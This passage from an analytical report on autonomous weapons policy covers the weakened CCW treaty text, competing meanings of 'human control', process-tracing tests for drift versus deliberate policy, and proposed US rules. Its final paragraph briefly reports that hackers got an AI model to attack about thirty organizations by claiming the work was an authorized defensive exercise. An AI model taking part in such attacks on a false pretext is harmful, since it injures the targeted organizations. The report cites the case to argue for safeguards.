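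The July draft would have prohibited the use of these weapons where nobody could anticipate and limit their effects as the law of war requires. It also called for human judgment and control, listed four practical measures for exercising them, and called for weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, but regretted that it did not ban weapons that target people and no longer restricted targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Without that restriction, a weapon could attack a bus that had carried soldiers in the morning and was back in civilian service by the time of the strike.

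On September 3 the chair dropped another paragraph. An earlier version of it, in the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), told states not to make, acquire or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. Switzerland called the remaining text the minimum for moving forward and warned against further deletions. The United States and Russia wanted more changes, which the American delegate described as largely a technical matter of stating the law accurately.

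### The last fifteen hours

The Washington Post later reported that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the final day, with the UN cameras off and no civil society observers in the room, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. Each of the two delegations had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number many other countries had. One of the Post's sources likened the editing to "death by a thousand small cuts", as Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* words it.

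| Provision | Before the last day | In the final report |
|---|---|---|
| Only objects that are military by nature | Gone by July | Absent |
| No making or acquiring of weapons that cannot comply with the law of war | Gone by September 3 | Absent |
| Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable weapons | Present | Removed |
| Ethical considerations | Present | Removed |
| Human review of targets that AI has identified | Present, according to the Post | Removed, according to the Post |
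| Control and human judgment as a condition of complying with the law | Present | Kept |

The evidence for most of these cuts is good. Human Rights Watch reports many of the same deletions in *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) and also blames Russia and the United States, among others. It adds that the final text no longer mentions the design and development of weapons and covers only the law of war, whereas the draft covered all international law.

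There is less evidence that the clause on human review was cut. Human Rights Watch doesn't list it among the cuts, and retellings of the Post's report differ on whether it covered all targets that AI had identified or only "certain" ones. But Panama's delegate complained a week later that the final report lacked practical guidance on applying human judgment and control, which fits the Post's account. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the drafts of July 7 and September 3 beside the final report, so outsiders can compare the versions, but they can't see who asked for each deletion.

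A strict version of the clause would have ruled out sending a Hornet to find its own targets. It would have done less to prevent hurried approvals, because an officer who spends 20 seconds on a target has reviewed it in some sense.

The deletions resemble the fifteen cuts to review time, since each probably had a respectable legal argument behind it. But the same lawyers made many of them in one day, with the earlier draft in front of them, so they almost certainly saw the combined effect. Gradual, unplanned change is therefore a poor explanation for the loss of the safeguards. This doesn't show that their governments had decided to let machines choose human targets, because a government may oppose an international rule simply to avoid limiting its future choices.

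### Two more years

The treaty's members met again from November 16 to 20 to decide what to do with the text. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on a binding agreement. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Ukraine was among the countries that supported or were open to a new protocol, LB.ua reported, although Ukraine's defense ministry has made full drone autonomy a goal.

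CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the delegates agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. The expert group will recommend whether the accord should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross thought the conference had missed an opportunity. A month earlier, 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly, which can decide by majority vote, had backed a resolution calling for negotiations.

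At the September preparatory meeting, the American and French delegates both said the group still had to work out how states should review weapons that they modify, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. This matters for the handoff thesis because new software may be all it takes to turn a drone that only finishes attacks into one that chooses its targets.

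The delay also does harm, because the weapons are spreading while diplomats talk. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute pointed out that individuals and criminal groups can already buy or build some autonomous weapons, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026).

### London and Shenzhen

In June 2026, Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that British defense officials were considering whether to lift requirements that humans always choose targets. One official told the newspaper that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO countries were having similar debates.

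This is the prisoner's dilemma between rival armies again, but British software doesn't get better at recognizing civilians when an enemy disregards human control. If ministers openly dropped the rule for this reason, that would be an explicit policy decision. The Financial Times reported that officials were still weighing the change.

Britain's published policy was already looser than a rule that people must always choose the targets. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and accepted that people could control a system by setting its limits in advance. A future government could therefore allow a weapon like the Hornet and say, with some justification, that the policy had not changed.

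On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the Prime Minister's Office, he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham's main concern was the loss of control over AI as a whole. A country could keep overall control of AI and still let a drone choose which truck to hit, so the statement doesn't settle the question defense officials were discussing in June.

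The American and Chinese leaders were vaguer still when they met in Shenzhen that month. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that President Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that neither side included that agreement in its written statements after the talks.

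Without a text, nobody can check whether the two governments meant the same thing by "involved". The word could cover a hurried approval, or sending a weapon into an area to find its own targets. Xi Jinping and Joe Biden made a much narrower promise in 2024. According to the White House's written account, it was that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which specifies both the weapon and the decision. On ordinary weapons, both countries had refused earlier in 2026 to sign a joint declaration at an international summit in Spain on the responsible military use of AI, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

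### What counts as human control?

Nearly every government, including those that oppose a treaty, says that people should control the use of force. At the September preparatory meeting, Russia's delegate called human control important for complying with the law of war, but said each state should decide what form it takes. The delegate also saw large advantages in autonomous weapons and no convincing case for new restrictions. Russia has therefore taken a public position on autonomous weapons in general, but not on what any particular weapon may attack.

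Other delegations kept similar flexibility. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgment" set no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct human control. Italy's delegate said that people could exercise control "directly or indirectly". The final version also changed the draft's "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment", which could suggest that the control need not be human. According to another United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the original wording but accepted the change because the text makes clear elsewhere that humans exercise the control.

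The phrase can cover at least four arrangements.

| What "human control" might mean | Who chooses the target? | Would it allow a Hornet to search an area and attack? |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each target | The person | No |
| A person can watch and stop each attack | The weapon, unless the person steps in | Only while someone can watch and stop it |
| A commander sets the area and the kinds of target | The weapon | Yes |
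| Officials test and approve the weapon before use | The weapon | Yes |

An army could move from the top of this table to the bottom over ten years and still truthfully say at every stage that people controlled its weapons. Its government would never have to break a promise or announce a new policy. Bode notes that governments have endorsed "human oversight" and similar phrases in several international documents without settling how much oversight is enough. What armies do in practice then sets the standard, as Bode argues it did with air defense.

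As with the American directive, vague wording can be defended on the grounds that different weapons need different rules. It also gives opposing governments a place to start negotiating. In den Bosch told delegates that the group's work was not complete. The vagueness becomes a problem when a government cites its support for human control as evidence that it has already set a limit.

### What people say when someone asks them

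In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) put the question to the public in more precise terms than most of these statements use. In January 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people online for them, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, three lethal and three non-lethal, from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Each set of three ranged from advice to full autonomy.

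In all nine countries, people were more comfortable with the non-lethal uses. Among the lethal uses, support fell as the software did more, and it was lowest in every country for a defense system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Britain was the only country where the average rating for that system, 3.89, fell below the midpoint of 4. A few months later, British officials were considering whether to drop the rule that humans choose targets.

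Support was strongly linked to people's opinions of AI in general. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of AI's perceived benefits went with 0.45 points more support for the six uses overall, and each extra point of hawkishness went with 0.17 points more. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions had almost no connection with overall support, but it predicted lower support for the fully autonomous lethal system. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more in favor of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people may think their own army needs a technology because it is dangerous.

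These results show that people distinguish between software that advises and software that kills by itself, a distinction that the term "human control" can hide. They don't show that voters would have refused to hand lethal decisions to AI if asked. The wording probably made the autonomous system sound more acceptable than some real ones, because it described a defensive system that destroyed "enemy units" and didn't mention mistakes or civilians. Respondents also rated the use of AI to identify potential targets for air strikes, but that question didn't say how long a person would spend checking each target.

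## What evidence would tell drift from deliberate policy?

Governments use "human control" so loosely that their statements are a poor guide to whether a change came about through open policy, deliberate incrementalism, drift, or drift with later ratification. The history of the change is more useful, including who approved each step, in what order, and what they knew at the time.

Political scientists call this kind of investigation process tracing. Bennett and Checkel (2012), in *Process Tracing*, define it as analysing evidence from within one case to develop or test explanations of it. They illustrate it with a row of fifty dominoes lying flat on a table. The first domino may have knocked down the others in turn, or somebody may have bumped the table. An investigator could ask whether anyone heard the dominoes fall one after another, and look at the positions they landed in.

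The method suits the handoff thesis because few armies use these systems, and those armies differ in too many ways for a statistical comparison to prove much. A researcher can instead work out what each explanation predicts about one army and check the predictions against that army's files.

### Six things to look for

| What to find out | Open policy | Deliberate incrementalism | Drift | Drift with later ratification |
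|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which came first, the rule or the practice? | The rule | The practice | The practice, and no rule followed | The practice, then a rule |
| Do planning papers name the end state? | Yes, in public | Yes, within a small group | No | Only once the practice exists |
| Did anyone compare the whole series of steps with the starting point? | Yes, before approval | Privately, if at all | No | Perhaps, while writing the rule |
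| Who could have stopped it? | Leaders who had the whole proposal | Leaders who saw it only in parts | Many officials, each for one step | The same officials, then whoever signed the rule |
| Did officials record refusals? | Yes, with reasons | Some, in scattered files | Rarely | Rarely before the rule |
| Did failures lead to reversals? | After a formal review | Seldom | Sometimes, if a leader noticed | Less often once the rule existed |

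Dates are usually the easiest of these facts to establish, but they are mainly evidence against open policy. Officials who want to avoid a debate have good reason to delay writing a rule, so deliberate incrementalism predicts the same order of events as drift. Drift also looks the same as later ratification until someone signs the rule.

Planning papers are better evidence of intention. Anyone who intends a large change has to arrange factories, budgets and training courses years ahead, which is hard to do without writing down what they are for. But a forecast doesn't always show intention, since a staff officer may write that machines will choose targets by 2035 either because the army wants this or because it expects an enemy to do it first.

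In the example of the fifteen cuts to review time, a study that compared 21 seconds with the original ten minutes would show that somebody had considered the whole reduction. Under drift, each request would compare the proposed time only with the current one.

Someone could nearly always have stopped the change, so what that person was shown is better evidence than whether they had the power to stop it. Suppose a minister must sign any purchase above $100 million, and an army builds up a drone program through four purchases of $95 million each. That pattern suggests someone split the program to avoid needing the minister's signature. If four offices had separately spent $20 million, $35 million, $60 million and $90 million, drift would be more likely.

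A working policy has limits, so officials should turn down some requests that fall outside them. A file without refusals is hard to interpret, because units may not ask for what they know they can't have. Some files may also explain refusals much better than approvals. Hegseth's counter-drone memo requires a signed explanation for every rejected request, but ExecutiveGov's account of it mentions no such requirement for approvals.

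Reversals are the weakest of the six kinds of evidence. Leaders who never chose a practice have no reason to defend it, so they may drop it quickly after a failure, while those who intended it are more likely to fix the fault and carry on. But engineers who have grown used to a fault also fix it and carry on, as NASA's did.

### Ruling out and confirming

*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sorts evidence by how much it could prove. A hoop test looks for a fact that must be true if an explanation is right. An explanation that fails is ruled out, but one that passes merely remains possible. A smoking-gun test looks for a fact that would be very unlikely unless the explanation were right. Passing strongly confirms the explanation, while failing only weakens it somewhat.

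Two Ukrainian cases can be put to a hoop test, which an explanation must pass to remain viable. If later ratification explains the country's pursuit of autonomous drones, the drones must have been choosing targets before any leader endorsed the idea. Fedorov endorsed it before the earliest reported autonomous killing, so later ratification doesn't explain the pursuit. It could still explain Delta, the battlefield software, because soldiers were relying on it before the government formally approved it. But the ministry could have been planning to approve Delta all along, so this doesn't prove that the software's growth was drift.

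An email in which a senior official tells staff to buy a targeting system in five parts, so that no committee will debate whether machines may choose human targets, would strongly confirm deliberate incrementalism. No such email has come to light in any of the main cases, but its absence is much weaker evidence against a deliberate policy, because careful officials don't put such things in writing.

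Collier calls evidence "doubly decisive" when it confirms one explanation and rules out its rivals. An example would be a minister's signed decision that machines may choose human targets, dated before any machine did. The weakest evidence, which Collier calls "straws in the wind", makes an explanation only slightly more or less likely.

Bennett and Checkel add that people's private explanations of their actions, and what they choose not to do, can reveal their motives. They compare such evidence to a dye that doctors inject, which shows how blood flows through a damaged heart but has no effect on the heart. The Israeli commander's book about removing the "human bottleneck" comes close to this kind of evidence, although he wrote it for publication.

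Collier warns that the same document can also count as a different test for different readers. The Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine describes future systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it. This passage is nearly a smoking gun for intention if read as a plan, but only a straw in the wind if read as a forecast. Bloomberg reports that the previous version dates from September 2024. Drafts written between the two versions, with reviewers' comments, would probably reveal which reading is right by showing who proposed the passage and whether anyone objected.

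In a 2019 addendum, Collier cites work by the political scientist Sherry Zaks on another mistake, assuming that rival explanations always exclude one another. For example, evidence that an army openly decided to buy autonomous drones is not evidence against drift in its reviews of target lists. A researcher has to identify which choice moved from people to software before testing who, if anyone, decided to move it.

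### Two facts and some arithmetic

Most evidence falls between a straw in the wind and a smoking gun. Collier's addendum recommends Bayesian methods, which treat the strength of evidence as a matter of degree. The researcher estimates how likely a fact would be under each explanation, then updates the odds between the explanations accordingly.

In an example with invented figures, software now chooses targets in 200 armies. This happened by drift in 100 of them and by open policy in the other 100. A researcher studying one of these armies therefore starts with even odds that it happened by drift.

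The researcher first learns that the practice came before the rule. The probability of this is 0.8 under drift. It is 0.3 under open policy, because governments sometimes run trials before they write rules. That leaves 80 drifting armies and 30 deliberate ones, so the probability of drift is now 80/110, or about 73 percent.

The researcher then finds that the government had requested money for the end state in advance. The probability of this is 0.2 under drift and 0.7 under open policy. That leaves 16 of the 80 drifting armies and 21 of the 30 deliberate ones, so the probability of drift falls to 16 out of 37, or about 43 percent. The odds of drift against open policy are 1 × (0.8 ÷ 0.3) × (0.2 ÷ 0.7), or about 0.76 to 1.

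The starting point matters a great deal. Given the same two facts, a researcher who began 80 percent sure of drift would end at about 75 percent, and one who began at 20 percent would end at about 16. The probabilities assigned to the facts matter as much. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the Pentagon's real request for fiscal 2027 includes $53.6 billion to expand drone production. But this isn't a request for weapons that choose their own targets, and a drifting army might well make it. If the probability of the request under drift were 0.5 instead of 0.2, the two facts together would leave drift at about 66 percent.

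Multiplying the numbers like this also assumes that neither fact affects the other. If the ministry asked for money partly because its units were already using the drones, the researcher would be wrong to treat the request as independent evidence of a plan.

A larger problem is that the example includes only two explanations, drift and open policy. Suppose we add 100 armies that got there by deliberate incrementalism, of which 80 had the practice before the rule, and that 60 percent of those 80 had also asked for money in advance. That leaves 48 armies, alongside the 16 from drift and the 21 from open policy, so the probabilities are now about 56 percent for deliberate incrementalism, 25 for open policy and 19 for drift. One would expect both a late rule and an early budget from officials who intend a change and put off the rule, even though the two had seemed to point in opposite directions.

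### Which records would settle it?

| Record | What it would show | Can the public see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Senior-review approvals and waivers | Whether officials approved a weapon before its first use, and for which targets | No |
| Target rejection rates | How often officers refused what the software proposed | No |
| Software change logs | When a weapon or program took on a new task, and who agreed to it | No |
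| Contract amendments | When a supplier's limits changed | Partly, after a lawsuit |
| Reports to Congress | Which weapons officials approved, exempted from review by waiver, or turned down | The laws that require them, but apparently not the reports |

The United States has the most promising paper trail, because three recent defense laws require the Pentagon to tell Congress about autonomous weapons. The first is U.S. Congress' *FY2024 NDAA, Section 251* (2023), part of the annual defense law, the National Defense Authorization Act. It requires the defense secretary to brief the defense committees of both chambers within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, explaining what changed and why.

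A researcher would want to know the reasons for a change, but the law requires a briefing, which may leave no document for outsiders to request later. If the Pentagon met the president's September deadline for revising the directive, the committees should have had their briefing by early October, but no account of it seems to be public.

The U.S. Congress's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, requires a yearly report with four lists of lethal autonomous weapons: those that senior officials approved, those that received a waiver, those under review, and those that officials did not approve. The first two lists must include dates, so anyone who knew when a unit first used one of these weapons could see whether approval came first. An entry on the fourth list would be good evidence that the review sets real limits.

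The secretary must submit each report in unclassified form but may put some of it in a classified annex. The first report was due on December 31, 2025, and no public copy appears to exist. That report had to cover all earlier periods the secretary considered relevant, so it could settle whether any weapon has ever gone through the review.

The newest of the three laws, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, requires the secretary to notify the committees in writing within 30 days of each waiver, describing the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long it should last. The law also adds legal reviews to the yearly reports.

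These laws have gaps that matter for the handoff thesis. If officials decide that a weapon is exempt from senior review, it belongs on none of the four lists. Prototypes might also be left off, because the directive does not regulate research, experiments or prototyping, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), a War on the Rocks article by a former official whose office rewrote the directive. The Congressional Research Service noted in April 2026 that Congress had not legislated on the department's use of AI models. A program like Maven, which proposes targets but is not a weapon, could therefore take over most of the target selection without appearing in any of these reports.

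Test records could partly fill the gap for weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the directive requires engineers to retest a weapon when its operating state changes, for example through machine learning. A series of such tests would show when the weapon gained each new ability. Risk assessments would show what officials knew when they approved the next step. In the Government Accountability Office's survey of ten AI projects, six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment, according to KJZZ.

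Outsiders know most about the contracts, thanks to The Intercept's lawsuit. But the documents released by September included only one contract for work on classified networks, OpenAI's. Biddle reported that The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' contracts for such work. Those would show whether every company accepted the same terms or whether officials made concessions to some on target selection.

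Congress may require more records. A draft of the 2027 defense act would require autonomous weapons to record the data and logic behind each target selection, and would set up a repository for failures, unintended behavior and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). An incident like the F-16 pilot's attack on a Patriot radar in 2003, which came between the two fatal shootdowns, would belong in that repository. As of mid-November, Congress had not agreed on a final version, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

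### A strike that nobody could trace

On the night of February 2, 2024, American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few meters away. That month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said computer vision had helped find the targets. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent the family a letter of condolence.

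In Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, reporters asked whether AI had contributed to the error. A military spokesperson first said that a comprehensive internal investigation had found no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing whether this strike is one of the 85" that Moore had described.

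Both statements can be true if the investigators never checked whether software proposed a target, since they would then have found no indication that it did. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths in war, has reviewed hundreds of the American military's assessments of civilian harm and found that they do not cover the technology used in choosing targets.

Officials can declassify a secret log, or show it to members of Congress behind closed doors, but if nobody kept a log, even the secretary of defense can't find out what happened. Keeping one should be possible. According to Airwars, the American agency that analyzes satellite images uses AI so routinely that it created a standard label for intelligence products made by AI. If that label stayed attached when the information reached a strike file, a spokesperson could have answered the question about al-Rawi in minutes.

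The bombing of the school at Minab raised the same difficulty within days. An expert quoted in The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) thought an AI error was possible, but said it was hard to tell without knowing what intelligence went into the system and how it generated targets. Later reporting provided some of this information, mostly from anonymous officials.

Missing records don't always count against an explanation. *Process Tracing and the Problem of Missing Data* (Gonzalez-Ocantos and LaPorte, 2021) advises researchers to consider first why the people involved would or wouldn't leave traces of their actions and motives. A government that openly chose to delegate lethal decisions should have a public record of that choice, so the lack of one counts against open policy. But the lack of any mention of delegation as a goal in the files does very little to separate deliberate incrementalism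 from drift, because officials who wanted to avoid a debate would have kept quiet about the goal, and officials who were drifting wouldn't have had one.

Failing to find a written decision is also stronger evidence of drift when more of the files are open. Suppose, with invented figures again, that a paper naming the end state exists in 70 of the 100 deliberate armies and 20 of the 100 drifting ones. A researcher who sees every file would find no such paper in 30 deliberate armies and 80 drifting ones, so finding none raises the probability of drift from 50 to 73 percent. But if the researcher would come across only one in ten of the papers that exist, the search would find none in 93 deliberate armies and 98 drifting ones, and the probability would rise only to 51 percent. Someone who argues that no government decided because no decision has come to light is usually much closer to the second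 case than the first.

Gonzalez-Ocantos and LaPorte also suggest testing the mechanism elsewhere when evidence from the case is unavailable. An army may never release its wartime rejection rates, but a test with false targets in the review queue would show whether reviewers can make a real decision in 20 seconds, though it couldn't prove what happened in Gaza.

A third suggestion is to decide which missing steps are essential to the argument. The handoff thesis depends on what senior leaders did, so the minutes of a minister's meetings matter more than the logs of one drone unit.

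Congress could open some of these files. Democrats, who take control of both chambers in January 2027, have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, including its contracting, The Legal 500 reports. But President Trump has directed federal contractors to tell the White House when Congress requests information about their government work, and to coordinate with the White House on those requests, according to a news summary carried with Defense Daily's *Officials*. A committee that asks a supplier how its model ranks targets may now have to negotiate with the White House as well.

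### Verdicts on five cases

The table applies the tests to five cases. High confidence means public statements or signed documents from people with authority support the verdict. Medium means the events fit the verdict but the intentions are uncertain, and low means the most important records are secret or disputed.

| Case | Did the practice come before a rule? | Did leaders name the end state in advance? | Verdict | Confidence |
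|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air defense | Not for each weapon, but decades before the general rule of 2012 | Yes, automatic fire at missiles | Open decisions on individual weapons, with later ratification of the general practice | High |
| | Yes, for Patriot crews' habit of deferring to the software | No | Drift | Medium |
| Ukraine | Not for autonomous drones | Yes, in January 2023 | Open policy on the aim of autonomy | High |
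| | Yes, for Delta | No | Drift with later ratification | Medium |
| Gaza | Officers say they used Lavender as an aid before a sweeping approval | A commander's book did | Closest to deliberate incrementalism | Low |
| US contracts | No, the order came before the new clauses | Yes, an end to suppliers' limits | Open policy on who sets the limits | High |
| | Unknown for target selection | No | Undecided between drift and deliberate incrementalism | Low |
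| US reorganization | No, the announcement came before the command | Yes, many more autonomous systems | Open policy on buying and organizing | High |
| | Unknown for target selection | Only in unpublished doctrine, as a possibility | Deliberate incrementalism slightly ahead of drift | Low |

The verdict on Gaza rests on Abraham's anonymous sources, whose main claim the Israeli military denies. If the sources are right, whoever approved the lists knew the error rate and went ahead, which rules out pure drift for this step. Deliberate incrementalism still fits poorly, because the approval was one large step rather than a series of small ones. Rejection rates, or an order setting out what officers had to check, would strengthen or weaken the verdict.

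In Ukraine, the high confidence applies only to the general aim, not to what a drone may attack. The most useful records on that second point would be the target lists loaded into the Hornet and the names of the people who approved them.

The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that Hegseth announced the new American command in a speech to hundreds of junior officers and enlisted personnel. That is clearly not drift. It is less certain who could stop the command. Vincent reports that a new combatant command needs authorization in law, while The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create one under existing powers. Support in Congress looked doubtful in early December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA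 Support Looks Tenuous*. If lawmakers refused to authorize the command and Hegseth built most of it anyway by delegating powers he already has, that would be evidence of a plan carried out in pieces.

There is little evidence either way on American target selection. It slightly favors deliberate incrementalism, because somebody wrote the doctrine's chapter on AI that initiates actions and the Pentagon did not publish it. But the article in War on the Rocks describes a department in which many people wrongly believed that the directive banned autonomous weapons. People who misunderstand a policy that badly are unlikely to be carrying out a secret plan based on it, and they can't be following the open one either. Of all the evidence in the American record, their confusion fits drift best.

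The next yearly report under section 1066 is due on December 31, 2026. If its list of approvals includes a weapon that may select people as targets, then for that weapon at least, three senior officials will have made the decision that, according to the handoff thesis, nobody makes. If all four lists are empty, the committees will still have to find out the number of weapons that officials have declared exempt.

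## Which rules would force an explicit decision, and would they work?

Congress learns from the yearly reports which autonomous weapons officials have approved, but only after the fact. In 2026, senators, think tanks and writers on military affairs proposed rules that would require someone to decide beforehand. For each proposal, it helps to ask which change it would delay, who would then have to decide, and how easily that decision could become a routine signature.

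### Turning the directive into law

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft of the fiscal 2027 defense act. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) credit the rules to Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. But the Arms Control Association traces most of the text to a bill by two other Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and large parts to one by Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

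The draft would write the senior review in Directive 3000.09 into statute. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in statute, so it could not waive the review once the draft became law. The same three officials would still make the decision, and for the same kinds of weapon.

The amendment would do less than O'Shaughnessy and Oyer claim when they write that it would block the removal of people from the kill chain. The standard would still be "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has never required a person in the loop, and the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft does require that operators be able to supervise a system and stop it. Read strictly, this would rule out sending a drone like the Hornet beyond radio range, but it could also be read to require only a stop button that works while the radio link is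 up.

The draft also covers more than weapons. It would bar using AI to apply lethal force without appropriate human judgment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), and that might cover a program like Maven. But an officer who approves a target in 20 seconds could claim to have used judgment. The Pentagon's testing office would have to confirm that systems work against an enemy who adapts, but the department has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

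The argument against a statute is that the technology changes faster than Congress legislates. Emil Michael told a Senate hearing in May that the directive "absolutely needs updating" and that such policies should be revised more often than they have been, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. One of his examples was a space-based interceptor that would have about 90 seconds to hit a missile after launch. A badly worded legal definition could hamper such a weapon for years. Congress could avoid much of this problem by specifying in law who must decide and leaving the technical standards to the directive.

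Other senators also introduced bills. Kirsten Gillibrand's would ban offensive fully autonomous weapons (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill*, 2026). It would also stop AI from replacing human judgment in "high-consequence decisions". Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026) lists lethal targeting support among these decisions, which describes Maven's work well. But Responsible Statecraft reports that the bill would not restrict semi-autonomous systems. Gubrud (2015) had criticized the same gap in the first version of the directive, because it allowed any weapon that its makers could classify as semi-autonomous, including one meant to kill people.

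Adam Schiff's bill would require the Pentagon to name an accountable commander for every engagement that uses an AI-enabled weapon, including semi-autonomous ones, according to The Debrief. But a commander can be accountable for a strike without having decided on it, just as a Navy captain is accountable for a collision that happens while she is asleep.

None of this is law. On July 14, a vote to begin debate on the Senate's defense bill failed, 50 to 46. According to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, Democrats voted against it, though they had written most of the AI rules, and their leader cited military action against Iran and the bill's cost. Kelly had voted against the bill in committee for similar reasons. The House passed its own version on July 22. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported in mid-November that committee staff were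 negotiating a compromise, and that both bills will expire on January 3, 2027, if Congress doesn't finish. Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee after that, so the rules could return even if these bills expire.

### Five seconds

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed that Congress guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and it would not apply to defenses that have to react immediately.

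The group bases the number on research into attention, which it says shows that people can't form even a minimal picture of a situation in under about three seconds and gain little after about seven. One study it cites measured how long drivers need to understand the traffic around them, but an officer may have to find out who is inside a building. The group's own account of the Patriot shootdowns also suggests that five seconds is too short, because the group says that with ten seconds or less, it hardly mattered whether the system was in automatic or manual mode. The group calls the window a precondition for oversight and admits that time alone doesn't guarantee oversight.

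If the cuts to review time had continued past the fifteenth, the 22nd cut would have been the first to break the five-second rule, leaving about 4.4 seconds per target. An officer who took exactly five seconds could approve 720 targets an hour, and managers might start to treat the legal minimum as the normal time.

The waiver is the more useful part. If a Hornet is out of contact when it picks a target, nobody gets the five seconds, so a commander would have to sign an exception and Congress would be notified. The group wants this because whoever removes human approval would have to justify it. The waiver would become a formality if a commander could sign one for a whole campaign, or if Congress received hundreds of identical notices.

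### What counts as a weapon

Changing the definition of an autonomous weapon would change which systems go to the officials who already review such weapons, without creating a new procedure. CSIS researchers propose including targeting software in the definition. Officials would then have to make an explicit decision when a program like Maven no longer needed an officer to order a strike.

The researchers also write that the directive should cover any software agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". This wording is much broader than their formal definition and might include a program that only ranks targets. If senior officials had to approve hundreds of programs, they would probably start approving them in batches. CSIS wants American forces to experiment with autonomy now, in their own exercises, because Russia is already learning from combat.

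A Just Security article recommends a narrower update, in which the Pentagon would explain how tightly defined a "specific target group" has to be. A weapon limited to such a group avoids the senior review. Otherwise, a unit could stretch the term from five particular tanks to any armored vehicle in a valley without anyone above it having to decide.

The narrower update would be easier to apply, but it would leave the rules for target-list software unchanged. A clearer definition would also do little about weapons that can already act alone and are kept from doing so only by policy. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with drones that could prioritize targets on their own after losing the signal, although their operators still made the final selection.

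### A weapon that stops when nobody answers

When a person is on the loop, the weapon acts unless that person intervenes. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, wants the opposite default for high-stakes actions, so that the weapon would pause for a fixed time and abort unless authorization arrived. A separate mechanism would enforce the pause, preferably in hardware the AI can't control, because an enemy may be able to fool the AI. In 2025, hackers got an AI model to attack about thirty organizations by telling it the work was an authorized defensive exercise.

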